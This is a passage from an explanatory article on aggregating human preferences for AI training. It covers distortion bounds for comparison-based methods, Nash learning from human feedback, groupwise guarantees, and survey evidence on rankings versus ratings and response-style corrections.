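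The guarantee worsens as choices become more reliable because of the shape of the logistic curve. If the curve were a straight line, vote shares would give the average advantage exactly, but it is steepest where people are nearly indifferent and flattens as the utility gap grows. For $b = 5$, its slope is 1.25 at a gap of 0 but averages only 0.49 over gaps from 0 to 1. A mild preference can therefore shift the vote 2.5 times as much per unit of utility as the strongest possible preference, and this ratio is exactly the unavoidable factor. At $b = 1$, the curve is almost straight, and the two slopes differ by only 8%.

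Noisier choices do require more data. At $b = 1$, an answer with an average advantage of 0.1 gets only about 52.5% of the votes, and it takes around 1,600 comparisons for that lead to exceed two standard errors. Careless annotators would not help either, because errors indicate the strength of a preference only if they become rarer as the utility gap grows. An annotator who sometimes clicks at random adds noise unrelated to utility.

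Gölz and colleagues suppose that a person picks a worthless answer over a perfect one 1% of the time. Then $b$ is about 4.6 and the factor is 2.34, which they call quite reasonable for a worst case. But the factor is sensitive to this error rate, which nobody knows well. If people made the mistake once in 10,000 choices, the factor would be 4.6.

### How a large difference stays hidden

The proof of the lower bound extends the earlier 50–50 split between a strong minority and a mild majority to many answers, so that every comparison splits evenly. In an example with $b = 5$, about 20% of people have a utility of 1 for answer A and 0 for everything else. The other 80% have a utility of 0 for A and 0.1 for each of the other answers. The minority chooses A over another answer 99.3% of the time and the majority does so 38% of the time, so A gets half the votes. Comparisons between the other answers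 also split evenly, because everyone is indifferent between them. A's average utility is 0.20 and every other answer's is 0.08, so A is 2.5 times as good. But the comparisons don't distinguish A from the other answers, so with a thousand answers, a method finds A one time in a thousand. Weakening the majority's preference further, and adjusting the group sizes to keep the votes even, raises the ratio to the bound.

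This relies on each person making only one comparison. Suppose instead that everyone compares A with three other answers, and the developer records who made which choice. About 24% of people would choose A all three times and 19% would reject it all three times, whereas coin tosses would give 12.5% for each. A sufficiently elaborate method could use this pattern to find A.

Most methods would not, however. Gölz and colleagues extend the bound to people who make several comparisons, for any method that almost never picks an answer that loses to every other. This property is normally sensible, and standard training and most well-regarded voting rules have it. The proof tips the votes slightly against A, so that A narrowly loses every comparison and a method with this property has to reject it, even though it is the best answer.

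### Standard training and Nash learning

The distortion guarantee for standard training, which follows the Borda count, is worse than the unavoidable factor. At $b = 5$, Gölz and colleagues' formulas put its distortion between 3.5 and 6.4, even without a penalty for departing from the original model.

Restricting how far training can move the model can make the result far worse. In a construction from the same paper, almost all comparisons involve a popular answer C, which the original model hardly ever produces. Let $b$ be 10. One person in a thousand has a utility of 1 for answer B and 0 for the others, while everyone else has 1 for C, 0.1 for A and 0 for B. Both A and B nearly always lose to C, but B beats C slightly more often than A does because of its few supporters. If C appears in the data at least 1,100 times as often as each of the others, the reward model scores B above A. Training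 can't raise C's tiny probability by much without moving too far from the original model, so it replaces A with B, although A is 100 times as good on average. The worst-case loss under such a restriction grows exponentially with $b$, and it has no limit if the developer doesn't draw the two answers in each comparison independently.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) traces this exponential loss to the mismatch between the answers in the comparisons and the answers the original model produces. It studies a version of standard training that clips extreme rewards. The distortion of this version is within a constant factor of the optimum when there is no mismatch and otherwise grows roughly with $b$ times the logarithm of the mismatch, so the loss is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. Developers therefore have good reason to collect comparisons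 on answers from the model they are about to train, and to be wary of reusing old datasets.

Gölz and colleagues find that a different method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the unavoidable factor exactly. The method, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed in 2024, treats the comparisons as a game in which two players each choose a mix of answers and the player whose answer wins more votes is ahead. It selects a mix that no other permitted mix beats on average. This mix is a single answer if that answer beats all others, and a random choice among several if the majorities form a cycle.

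The proof is short. For any two answers, the shape of the logistic curve implies that

$$\text{share choosing } x \text{ over } y - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \tfrac{b}{4}\,\bar u(x) - \big(\sigma(b)-\tfrac12\big)\,\bar u(y),$$

where $\bar u$ is average utility. The coefficients are the two slopes from before, 1.25 and 0.49 at $b = 5$. The same inequality holds for mixes. Let $x$ be the Nash mix and $y$ the mix with the highest average utility. The Nash mix gets at least half the votes against any permitted mix, so the left side is at least zero. The best mix is therefore at most 1.25/0.49, or about 2.5, times as good.

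The Borda count's guarantee is weaker because an answer can get the highest count by doing well against other answers, without beating the best answer directly. This happens in case 2 when $b$ is 10. A narrowly beats both B and C, with 51% and 52% of the votes, so Nash learning selects A. But B beats C with 62%, which gives B the highest Borda count, so standard training selects B and loses the factor of 1.43. At $b = 5$, both methods select A.

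Gölz and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots by a Bradley–Terry fit to users' votes. The top-ranked chatbot could in principle be about $b$ times less useful to the average user than another on the list. The site also samples new and highly ranked models more often, and this kind of uneven pairing removes the limit on the loss.

### The same loss without disagreement

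A developer with a single annotator can run into the same problem, because a model has to handle many different prompts. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) describe a language model as a fixed set of strategies, such as answering directly or checking each step, and a mechanism that assigns a strategy to each prompt. In their account, training changes only the assignment. The model can't predict exactly which strategy suits each prompt, so it has to use the same one for many different prompts. Choosing that strategy resembles an election with the prompts as voters.

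Zhao and colleagues prove that for every original model and every training method, there are utilities for which comparisons lead to a loss that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This holds even with unlimited, error-free comparisons, and even if the strategies' utilities add up to 1 on each prompt. The example with ten groups and 100 answers shows where the square root comes from if we replace the groups with ten kinds of prompt that the model can't distinguish. Whitfill and Slocum's theorem about prompts shows that an algorithm must sometimes choose the wrong model, and this result shows how much worse that choice can be.

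One of the paper's examples has three prompts and three strategies. With specific numbers filled in, the utilities are:

| | Strategy A | Strategy B | Strategy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Prompt 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Prompt 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | **2.7** |

C is the best strategy overall, but it doesn't come first on any prompt. Its Borda count is 3 and A's is 4, so standard training would select A.

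Zhao and colleagues think this is why training on comparisons has been poor at teaching models to reason. Strategy C resembles backtracking, where a model stops to question its work and tries another approach. Backtracking makes answers longer, and in the solutions they examined by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, the vast majority of it served no purpose. But models are bad at judging when they need to backtrack, so the realistic choice is between doing it often and doing it rarely. If a direct answer is correct 90% of the time and backtracking would correct the other 10%, an annotator who dislikes unnecessary length prefers the direct answer in nine comparisons out of ten. Backtracking is still better as long as the drawback of the extra length is less than a tenth of the value of a correct answer.

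The researchers tested for such a dislike by generating two correct answers to each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro, an AI model standing in for a human annotator, chose the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases. It did so both when given standard annotator instructions and when simply asked to pick the better response.

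The experiment supports only part of the explanation. It shows that comparisons can penalise backtracking, but not that the penalty outweighs the benefit in a realistic dataset. Both answers were always correct, so the experiment left out cases where backtracking helps reach a correct answer, and preferring the shorter of two correct answers is reasonable. People might also judge differently from Gemini. When answers can be checked, developers can avoid the problem by rewarding correct answers directly. The problem is harder to avoid for tasks such as research reports, where someone has to judge the quality.

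Errors in the annotator's choices could in principle reveal how strong a preference is here too, but Zhao and colleagues doubt that they do in practice, because the developer would need to know exactly how errors depend on that strength. They give the example of an annotator who chooses an answer with utility $u$ over one with utility $v$ with probability $u/(u+v)$. This is also a Bradley–Terry model, but utility is now the positive strength $p$ instead of the score $r$. Choices depend only on the ratio of the utilities, so a prompt where they are 0.02 and 0.01 produces the same data as one where they are 1 and 0.5. Under this model, the worst-case loss grows in proportion to the number of strategies.

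They suggest having annotators declare a tie unless one answer is much better, which works when success is close to all or nothing. They think adding a small number of ratings is more promising.

### A guarantee for every group

The guarantees so far concern the average over everyone, so a method can meet them while serving one group badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, October 2026) presents a method that protects each group separately. It applies when the system knows which groups a user belongs to, perhaps from their account settings, and can give different users different answers.

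The groups can overlap, since one person may be over 45, a parent and a novice. If they didn't, the developer could run Nash learning on each group separately. Treating every combination as its own group would remove the overlap, but it would split the data into as many as $2^K$ parts for $K$ groups. The new method instead keeps one mix of answers for each group and gives each user a weighted blend of the mixes for all their groups. After each comparison, it updates the mix for each of the user's groups and gives more weight to groups whose mix would have done better than the blend.

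With enough comparisons, no single mix of answers beats the blend by more than a small margin within any group. The inequality behind Nash learning then gives the same factor as before, about 2.5 at $b = 5$, for every group at once, measured against the best single mix for that group. Each user needs to supply only one comparison. The total needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the smallest group's share of users.

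The factor approaches 1 for groups whose members share a favourite answer. So the remaining loss comes from disagreement within groups, and learning that someone is over 45 helps only if people over 45 want similar things. The developer should also include the whole population as one of the groups. Otherwise, good results for people who belong to several groups can make each group's average look acceptable even though everyone else does badly.

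Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They used six overlapping groups: everyone, people aged 45 and over, women, people with little coffee expertise, parents, and people who work from home. They trained the learning methods on one comparison per person and measured average utility from the ratings of people not used in training. The table shows the average distortion for whichever group did worst in each run.

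| Method | Worst-group distortion |
|---|---|
| New method, using group membership | 1.08 |
| Nash learning, same mix for everyone | 1.28 |
| Random coffee | 1.12 |

The gap between 1.08 and 1.28 is clear, with a 95% interval of 0.15 to 0.25. Serving a random coffee was better for the worst-off group than Nash learning. Learning a single mix moved everyone towards the majority's taste, which raised the overall average but hurt several groups.

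However, the researchers simulated these comparisons from each person's ratings on a scale of 1 to 5, letting the higher-rated coffee win and breaking ties at random. They used the same ratings as the true utilities, treating each step on the scale as equal and a 5 from one person as equal to a 5 from another. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of knowing people's groups if the ratings are accurate, but it can't test whether they are. The ratios also depend on counting a rating of 1 as zero utility. Counting it as a utility of 1 would bring them all closer to 1. The researchers had also explored the data and deliberately included groups with unusual tastes, so the gap may be larger than it would be for groups chosen before seeing the data.

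### What worst-case ratios predict about ordinary data

In the coffee study, the simulated choices contained no errors except in ties, so the theory set no limit on the worst-case distortion. Yet on the real ratings, Nash learning's distortion for the population as a whole was 1.005, which is almost no loss.

The loss can be large even when it is averaged over random situations instead of taken from the worst one. Caragiannis and Fehrs (2023), in *Beyond the worst case*, draw each person's utility for each option independently from the same distribution. If all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely, even picking an option at random loses at most a factor of 2, because every option has an expected average utility of 0.5 and none can exceed 1. But suppose nearly all utilities are 0, and on average just one person has a utility of 1 for just one option. Everyone else ranks the options arbitrarily,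 which hides the one preference that matters. Every rule based on rankings then loses a factor that grows in proportion to the number of options.

Large losses therefore occur only when a few people care a great deal and most hardly care at all. Tastes in coffee don't follow this pattern closely, and preferences about a chatbot's tone may not either. The Pell Grant example does, because the information is vital to a few students and a slight nuisance to the rest. The bounds give a developer reason to watch for such topics, but they don't measure how common those topics are. The developer also can't calculate the loss from the comparisons, because that would require knowing the utilities.

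A better worst-case guarantee also doesn't mean better results on a given dataset. Nash learning and standard training agree in most versions of the three-group example, and differ in case 2 only when $b$ is close to 10.

Even when the ratio is small, the loss may fall on a few people. Choosing B in case 2 reduces average utility by a factor of only 1.43, but group 1 gets an answer worth 1 instead of one worth 10.

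## Choose the question: what people do when they rank and when they rate

The distortion bounds assume that everyone has a fixed utility for each answer, and that rankings and comparisons reflect those utilities, exactly or with errors. If so, ratings contain all the information in a ranking, and more. But people may think differently when they rank than when they rate. Survey researchers have compared the two since the 1970s.

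Most of their experiments are about values. A parent who rates how important it is for a child to be honest, kind and obedient can call all three "very important". A parent who ranks them has to put one first and another last. Researchers who favour rankings think this is an advantage, because values matter most when they conflict. If someone rates honesty and kindness equally, we can't tell from the ratings whether they would tell a friend an unwelcome truth.

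### Ranking principles and ranking answers

A developer can ask people to rank principles, such as accuracy and kindness, or to rank whole AI answers. Each task forces a different trade-off. An answer combines accuracy, tone, length and other qualities, so comparing answers shows only which combination the annotator prefers.

Suppose an annotator gives accuracy twice as much weight as kindness. One answer is 1 point better on accuracy, and the other is 3 points better on kindness. The annotator picks the kinder answer, because 3 is more than 2 × 1, even though they would rank accuracy first. Someone who ranks kindness first would make the same choice. With many comparisons and a separate measure of each quality, the developer could estimate the weights, while a ranking of the qualities gives only their order.

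The survey evidence on values therefore applies most directly to developers who ask about principles. AI answers often differ visibly in quality, so annotators have less reason to rate them alike. But they still give many equal ratings, and as the HelpSteer2 data showed, they often prefer one of two answers they rated the same.

### The 1980 General Social Survey

*The measurement of values in surveys* (Alwin and Krosnick, 1985) uses an experiment in the General Social Survey, which interviews a national sample of American adults. In 1980, interviewers showed 1,468 people a list of 13 qualities a child might have. A random third rated each quality on a five-point scale from "not at all important" to "extremely important". The others did a shortened ranking, in which they picked the three most desirable qualities and the best of those, then the three least important and the least important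 of those.

*The Measurement of Values for Children* reports the experiment's results for the 973 parents in the sample. The table shows six of the qualities.

| Quality | Ranked among the top three | Rated "extremely important" |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 66% | 66% |
| Good sense and sound judgement | 41% | 40% |
| Obeys parents | 32% | 45% |
| Neat and clean | 6% | 25% |
| Good student | 6% | 24% |
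| Acts as a boy or girl should | 3% | 25% |

Rankings and ratings put the 13 qualities in almost the same order on average, with a correlation of 0.97. But the less popular qualities were much closer together in the ratings than in the rankings. Even the quality with the lowest mean rating came close to "very important".

The formats differed more in what they showed about individuals. The researchers used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying factors that explain why some answers go together. In the rankings they found a single factor, with self-direction (good sense, responsibility, curiosity) at one end and conformity (obedience, manners, cleanliness) at the other. In the ratings they found two factors with a correlation of 0.68, so parents who rated self-direction highly also tended to rate conformity highly.

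They then tried to predict where parents stood between self-direction and conformity from their education, occupation, income, race and religion. These characteristics explained 44% of the variation in the rankings and 27% in the ratings. This suggests the rankings measured the contrast between self-direction and conformity better, although this single dimension fitted the ranking data only moderately well.

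A developer who wanted to know only which principles a population values most could probably have used either format here. The choice matters more for learning who holds which values, and a developer has to learn that before treating groups differently.

### Equal ratings: laziness or sincerity

Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *Satisficing*, suspected that many people had avoided the effort of choosing. Satisficing is Herbert Simon's word for accepting a satisfactory solution instead of looking for the best one. Of the 468 people who rated the qualities, 9.8% gave all 13 the same rating, and about 42% gave the same rating to at least nine. People with less education varied their ratings less. The variance of a person's ratings averaged 0.32 among those who hadn't finished high school and 0.63 among college graduates.

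Krosnick and Alwin then removed the people who had differentiated least, a few at a time. Their model allowed for a general tendency to rate everything highly, so the correlation between self-direction and conformity started at −0.12 instead of the earlier 0.68. It fell to −0.43 when they kept only the 58% who had given the same rating to fewer than nine qualities, and to −0.47 after one more cut, so the ratings came to resemble the rankings. In *A test of the form-resistant correlation hypothesis* (1988), Krosnick and Alwin concluded from the same survey that ranking may be the better way to measure values.

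But removing people in this way can itself create a negative correlation. Suppose scores on two values are unrelated in the population and follow normal distributions. If we keep only the 58% of people whose two scores differ most, the correlation among them is about −0.25, because we dropped the people who scored similarly on both. This selection would also increase the variance of each score by about a third. Krosnick and Alwin found no such increase, so the selection probably doesn't explain the whole result.

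They also found that parents, who presumably care more about the subject, varied their ratings no more than people without children did. This casts some doubt on the idea that people rated everything alike because they didn't care. Some people may think all 13 qualities are very important. If so, their equal ratings are correct, and a ranking would force them to invent differences.

### What forced ranking builds into the data

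Rankings also create negative correlations, for a purely arithmetical reason. Everyone who ranks $k$ options gives out the same ranks, from 1 to $k$, so everyone's ranks have the same sum. The variance of that sum between people is zero. If the rank of each option has variance $\sigma^2$ and the average correlation between the ranks of two options is $\rho$, then

$$k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\rho\sigma^2 = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \rho = -\frac{1}{k-1}.$$

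Ranking makes the options' ranks negatively correlated on average, whatever people think of the options. The average correlation is −0.5 with three options and −1 with two, so if people rank helpfulness against harmlessness, the two will look like perfect opposites even if everyone values both.

Ratings can have the opposite problem. Suppose people's true values for three principles are unrelated, so the correlation between any two is 0. If people rank the principles, the correlations between the ranks will average −0.5. If they rate the principles instead, some people may give higher numbers than others to everything. When this tendency varies as much as the values do, the ratings of any two principles will have a correlation of +0.5.

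With 13 qualities, the forced average correlation is only −0.08, far too small to produce the strong contrast between self-direction and conformity. But *The Measurement of Values for Children* explains that in a factor model of rankings, the weights of the qualities on each factor must add up to zero, so every factor has some qualities at one end and some at the other. The format therefore guaranteed that the researchers would find some contrast, but the parents' answers determined which qualities were at each end.

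Hino and Imai (2008) also warn in *Ranking vs. Rating* that researchers often overlook the danger of applying factor analysis to rankings. A developer who groups annotators by how they rank principles could make the same mistake.

### Indifference and bad options

Rankings don't show how strongly people prefer one option to another, as the three-group example showed. They also don't show whether people have a preference at all or whether any option is acceptable. Someone who thinks two answers are equally good still has to put one first. If both answers are insulting, the less insulting one ranks higher, and the reward model learns from this pair exactly as it would from a choice between two excellent answers. Letting people declare a tie or reject both answers would capture some of this information.

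Jacoby (2011), in *Measuring Value Choices*, tested how often rankings reflect real preferences. In an October 2006 internet survey, American adults saw every possible set of three from five political values: freedom, equality, economic security, social order and morality. They chose the most and least important value in each set. Each pair of values appeared in three sets, so Jacoby could check whether people repeated their choices.

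Of the 812 people who completed all the sets, 83.5% made the same choice all three times for at least five of the ten pairs. Someone answering at random would do so for 2.5 pairs on average. Nobody was consistent on all ten. For each pair, Jacoby took the value that the person had chosen more often. These majority choices formed a complete ranking for 70% of people, and the others had at least one cycle.

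After the election in November, 652 people ranked the same five values directly. Jacoby calculated the correlation between each person's ranking and their earlier choices. The median was 0.70, which is good evidence that most people had a real order in mind. But 12% had a negative correlation, and six people almost exactly reversed their order. Two unrelated rankings of five options have a negative correlation a little under half the time, so the 12% could mean that up to about a quarter of people ranked the values more or less at random. Some people may also have changed their minds, although Jacoby found only slight signs of this.

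A developer can't tell from a single ranking who answered this way. Repeating a few comparisons can identify these people, and it also measures noise.

### When ratings predict better

In *Rankings, ratings, and the measurement of values* (1996), Maio, Roese and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from Krosnick and Alwin. They had the same people rank and rate 42 values, so differences between groups couldn't affect the comparison. The participants also gave their attitudes to 30 controversial issues and judged how acceptable 74 kinds of behaviour were.

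The researchers chose 18 pairs of a value and a related attitude in advance. They also paired the value of honesty with judgements of 18 dishonest acts, for 36 associations in total. They then measured each association in both the ratings and the rankings, and found that the associations were stronger overall in the ratings.

They also divided participants into thirds by how many values each person had rated differently. Ratings tended to do better than rankings in both the bottom and the middle thirds. If people gave equal ratings out of laziness, ratings should have done worst among those who differentiated least. The result fits the idea that many equal ratings are sincere and that forcing the people who give them to rank adds noise.

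Two differences from the 1980 survey may help explain the disagreement. Putting 42 values in order is very hard, whereas the 1980 survey's shortened ranking of 13 qualities involved only a few choices. The two studies also tried to predict different things. The 1980 analysis concerned the relative importance of two kinds of values. An attitude to a particular issue may depend more on how much someone cares about the relevant value in absolute terms, which a ranking doesn't record.

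A developer who wants to protect the worst-off group needs that absolute information too.

### Combining the tasks

Researchers have also kept ratings but tried to make people think harder about them. McCarty and Shrum tested two ways to do this, and Jacoby cites their work among several corrections that bring ratings close to the results of rankings. In rank-then-rate, people put all the values in order before rating them. In most-least, people first pick only the most and least important values, then rate the whole list.

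Both procedures spread the ratings out more than rating alone and left fewer of them bunched at the top of the scale. The results held for lists of 9 and 18 values, and for scales of 1 to 10 and 0 to 100. In a test across four Western countries, however, rank-then-rate led college students to differentiate more between the values, but not their parents.

More differentiation isn't necessarily an improvement, because someone who has just named a least important value may feel obliged to rate it lower, even if they consider it as important as the rest. The better evidence for most-least is that its ratings were also more strongly related to other things the values should predict. An annotator with six answers could mark the best and worst before rating them all, which takes only two choices instead of a full ranking.

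Graded comparisons are another compromise. *Scaled Paired Comparisons as an Alternative to Ratings and Rankings* (2025) compares one such method with ordinary rating scales for values connected with liberal democracy. The comparisons took longer but were more reliable and more valid. The study was exploratory, and it recommends the method mainly for options so popular, or so unpopular, that people tend to rate them all alike.

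### Why ratings don't contain comparisons

Rankings and ratings may also differ in accuracy. Ratings seem certain to be the better choice, because we can always turn two ratings into a comparison by checking which is higher. The comparison can't be more informative than the ratings it came from, because of the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory that processing data can't add information about their source.

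Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, accept the theorem but reject its use here, because it applies only if people would have made the same comparisons that we derive from their ratings. They tested this with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. They gave each task to 100 workers and randomly assigned them either to estimate numbers or to say which of two items had the higher number.

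To compare the formats, the researchers converted each worker's estimates for consecutive questions into comparisons and counted a tie as half an error. Five tasks had correct answers. For the other two, rating advertising taglines and rating the relevance of search results, "error" is how often workers disagreed with each other. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015), by the same team, gives revised figures. The table shows the error rates from both papers and the median times from the second.

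| Task | 2014: comparisons | 2014: converted ratings | 2015: comparisons | 2015: converted ratings | Time to compare | Time to rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
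| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of taglines | 29% | 31% | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparisons had fewer errors in all seven tasks in the first paper and in six in the second. The largest gap, for distances, shrank from 29 percentage points to 3. In the revised figures, comparisons have a big advantage only for circles and piano notes, where workers could see or hear a physical difference. Judging taglines is probably the task most like judging AI answers, and the two formats have about equal error rates there. People can also sincerely prefer different taglines, so disagreement in that task isn't the same as error.

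Shah and colleagues suggest that people don't compare two things by first giving each a number, which would explain the results. Constant differences between harsh and lenient workers can't explain them, because both ratings in each converted pair came from the same worker. A worker's standard could still have changed from one question to the next.

Comparing items saved less time per answer than the whole-task times suggest, because each question covered two items and workers therefore answered fewer questions. In the age task, ten ratings took 70 seconds, or 7 seconds each. If the workers who compared photographs saw five pairs, they took about 6 seconds per answer. For long lists, ranking can be much slower than rating. *The Measurement of Values for Children* cites an estimate that ranking values takes three times as long as rating them.

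### When comparisons estimate quality better

Comparisons may contain fewer errors than ratings, but each one gives less information. To weigh these against each other, Shah and colleagues suppose that each item has a true quality. A rating equals that quality plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma_c$. A comparison depends on the difference between two items' qualities plus an error with standard deviation $\sigma_o$, as in Thurstone's model. The developer spreads $n$ judgements evenly over $d$ items.

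Each item then gets $n/d$ ratings, so the expected squared error of its average rating is

$$\sigma_c^2\,\frac{d}{n}.$$

For comparisons, the researchers prove that the smallest worst-case error any method can guarantee lies between

$$b_\ell\,\sigma_o^2\,\frac{d}{n} \quad\text{and}\quad b_u\,\sigma_o^2\,\frac{d}{n},$$

where $b_\ell$ and $b_u$ depend on how spread out the qualities are relative to the noise. Comparisons are therefore better if $b_u\sigma_o^2 < \sigma_c^2$, and ratings are better if $b_\ell\sigma_o^2 > \sigma_c^2$. Both errors shrink in proportion to $d/n$, so once there are enough data for the theorem to apply, collecting more doesn't change which format is better.

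The theorem leaves a wide gap between the two conditions. With the constants in the 2014 paper, ratings must be at least nine times as noisy as comparisons before the theorem guarantees that comparisons are better.

A standard large-sample calculation gives a more useful threshold for many items of similar quality. The error from comparisons is about $\frac{\pi}{4}\sigma_o^2\, d/n$, so comparisons are better if $\sigma_o$ is less than about 1.13 times $\sigma_c$. If people compared two items by silently rating both and subtracting, the errors in the two ratings would combine to give $\sigma_o = \sqrt{2}\,\sigma_c \approx 1.41\,\sigma_c$, and ratings would be better. Comparisons are therefore better only if judging items side by side removes at least a fifth of this combined noise.

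This counts one comparison as equal to one rating. But with long AI answers, reading is most of the work, and an annotator has to read two answers to compare them. If one comparison takes as much work as two ratings, judging side by side has to remove about 44% of the noise to be as informative. Comparisons also become less useful when answers differ a lot. A pair that people order correctly 98% of the time gives only about a fifth as much information about the size of the gap as a pair that splits people evenly.

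Shah and colleagues also checked which format gave better estimates in practice. They repeatedly drew five workers at random from each format and combined their answers, this time keeping the ratings as numbers. They measured the squared error of the estimates and used Kendall's tau to measure how well the estimated order matched the true one. Tau is 1 for a perfect match and averages 0 for a random order.

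| Task | Squared error: comparisons | Squared error: ratings | Match with true order: comparisons | Match with true order: ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Distances | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Piano notes | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.30 |

Comparisons were clearly better than ratings at recovering the order, but their squared error was clearly lower only for distances. The researchers had rescaled both sets of estimates to the range of the true values, which gave the comparison estimates a scale that comparisons alone can't provide.

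They advise collecting a small sample in both formats on questions with known answers, measuring the noise, and then choosing a format. A developer can do this for factual accuracy. Matters of taste have no known answers, but asking the same annotator the same questions again would at least separate that person's inconsistency from disagreement between people.

If the developer chooses comparisons, which pairs people compare also matters. Shah and colleagues show that comparing every item with every other, or all of them with one reference item, makes the error grow as slowly as possible as the number of items increases. Comparing each item only with the next is much worse, because the errors add up along the chain. Shah and colleagues also cite advice to have people compare no more than seven options at a time, which is another reason to be cautious about a ranking of 42 values.

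### A test of whether the formats differ

The error rates in the seven tasks could differ partly by chance. Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, tested this without assuming Thurstone's model or any other. They used 2,017 direct comparisons and 1,671 comparisons derived from ratings, drawn from every task except the circles.

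For each pair of items, their method compares how often the first beats the second in each format, and combines the differences into one number. It then repeatedly shuffles the direct and derived comparisons together at random and recalculates the number. If the format made no difference, a result as large as the real one would occur about 0.3% of the time. The test doesn't always find a difference. When they applied it to the results of European football teams in two consecutive seasons, they found no significant change.

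This is good evidence that people's comparisons are not just their ratings in another form. It may be slightly weaker than the 0.3% suggests, because shuffling treats the comparisons as independent, although each worker supplied several. The test also pools all six tasks, so it doesn't identify the tasks in which the formats differ. Nor does it show which format is more accurate.

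## Correct for differences in how people use the scale

An annotator's rating depends on how good they think the answer is and on how they use the scale. Differences in scale use can cancel the main advantage of ratings, which is that they can distinguish case 1 of the three-group example from case 2.

In case 2, group 1 (40% of the people) values A, B and C at 10, 1 and 0, while the other groups are content with any of the three. If everyone reports these utilities, A's average rating is 8.8 and B's is 6.15. But suppose group 1 avoids strong statements and reports 5 plus a tenth of its utility. Its ratings are then 6, 5.1 and 5. The averages become 7.2 for A, 7.79 for B and 7.65 for C, so B wins.

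One fix is to stretch each group's ratings to run from 0 to 1. This turns group 1's ratings into 1, 0.1 and 0, which is right. But it turns group 2's ratings of 8, 10 and 9 into 0, 1 and 0.5, which treats a slight preference as a strong one. The averages are now 0.40, 0.515 and 0.425, and B still wins.

The developer can't tell from the ratings what went wrong, or whether anything did. People who give ratings of 6, 5.1 and 5 may feel strongly but avoid the ends of the scale, or they may hardly care, in which case B really is the best answer. Every correction therefore involves a judgement about whose differences should count equally.

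### Response styles across countries and languages

Survey researchers use the term "response style" for a habit of answering in a certain way, whatever the question. Some people tend to agree with statements and others to disagree. Some favour the ends of the scale and others the middle. *Rating versus ranking* (Harzing, Baldueza and colleagues, 2009) cites studies that found more extreme answers in Latin America and more middle answers in East Asia.

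Translation can also change how positive a label sounds. In one study they cite, people rated the positivity of various labels. The English words "good" and "very good" scored 74 and 87, while their Japanese equivalents scored 91 and 101. The Japanese "good" was stronger than the English "very good", and the step between the two labels was smaller in Japanese. Keeping the form in English doesn't solve this, because people seem to give more neutral answers in a foreign language, which makes countries look more alike than they are.

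These habits bias a reward model trained on everyone's pooled ratings. Suppose half of the annotators use the whole scale from 1 to 7 and half stay between 3 and 5. The first group rates answer A at 7 and answer B at 1. The second group prefers B just as strongly, but rates A at 3 and B at 5. The mean ratings are 5 for A and 3 for B, so the reward model scores A two points higher even though the annotators are evenly split.

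The bias also affects which prompts matter most in training. If people who use the whole scale rate one prompt's answers and cautious people rate another's, equal differences in quality might produce reward gaps of 6 and 2. As with the medical and stylistic prompts earlier, the trained model would then give the better answer less reliably on the prompt with the smaller gap. Leniency does less harm, because an annotator who adds a point to every answer to a prompt changes only that prompt's zero point, which cancels. But leniency does matter if different people rate the answers to the same prompt.

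Harzing and colleagues tested two remedies on 1,965 undergraduates and 1,714 MBA students in 16 countries. One was a seven-point scale instead of a five-point scale, which lets people with fairly strong opinions choose an answer short of the extreme. The other was to describe a management problem and have people rank their three favourite solutions. They conclude that both reduced the effects of response style and language, and that ranking was generally better.

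Part of that result is true by definition, since a ranking has no scale whose ends people could favour. A more informative test was whether the answers grouped countries in the same way as an earlier large study of culture. But the format wasn't the only difference, because one group ranked solutions to concrete problems while the other rated general statements.

Extreme answers may also reflect confidence, not just style. *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (2017) reports that people who had learned more about differences between countries gave more extreme answers to questions about behaviour, probably because they were more confident. A correction that removes extremity would then remove information about confidence along with style.

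### Subtracting the mean and dividing by the spread

The simplest correction subtracts each rater's mean from their ratings. This assumes that all raters would have the same mean if they used the scale the same way. When everyone rates the same answers, the correction can't change which one scores highest, because it shifts all the scores by the same amount. It can change the result when raters see different answers, and can make it much worse. If one person rates two excellent answers 6 and 7, and another rates two poor ones 2 and 3, subtracting the means turns both pairs into −0.5 and 0.5, so the worse excellent answer scores below the better poor one.

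Dividing by each rater's standard deviation as well assumes that everyone's feelings vary equally. Stretching the ratings to run from 0 to 1 makes the same assumption but measures the spread differently. The table shows what each correction does to case 2 when group 1 bunches its ratings near the middle.

| Treatment of the ratings | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 | 7.79 | 7.65 | B |
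| Subtract each group's mean | −0.35 | 0.24 | 0.10 | B |
| Also divide by its standard deviation | −0.17 | 0.19 | −0.02 | B |
| Stretch to run from 0 to 1 | 0.40 | 0.515 | 0.425 | B |
| True average utility | 8.8 | 6.15 | 5.65 | A |

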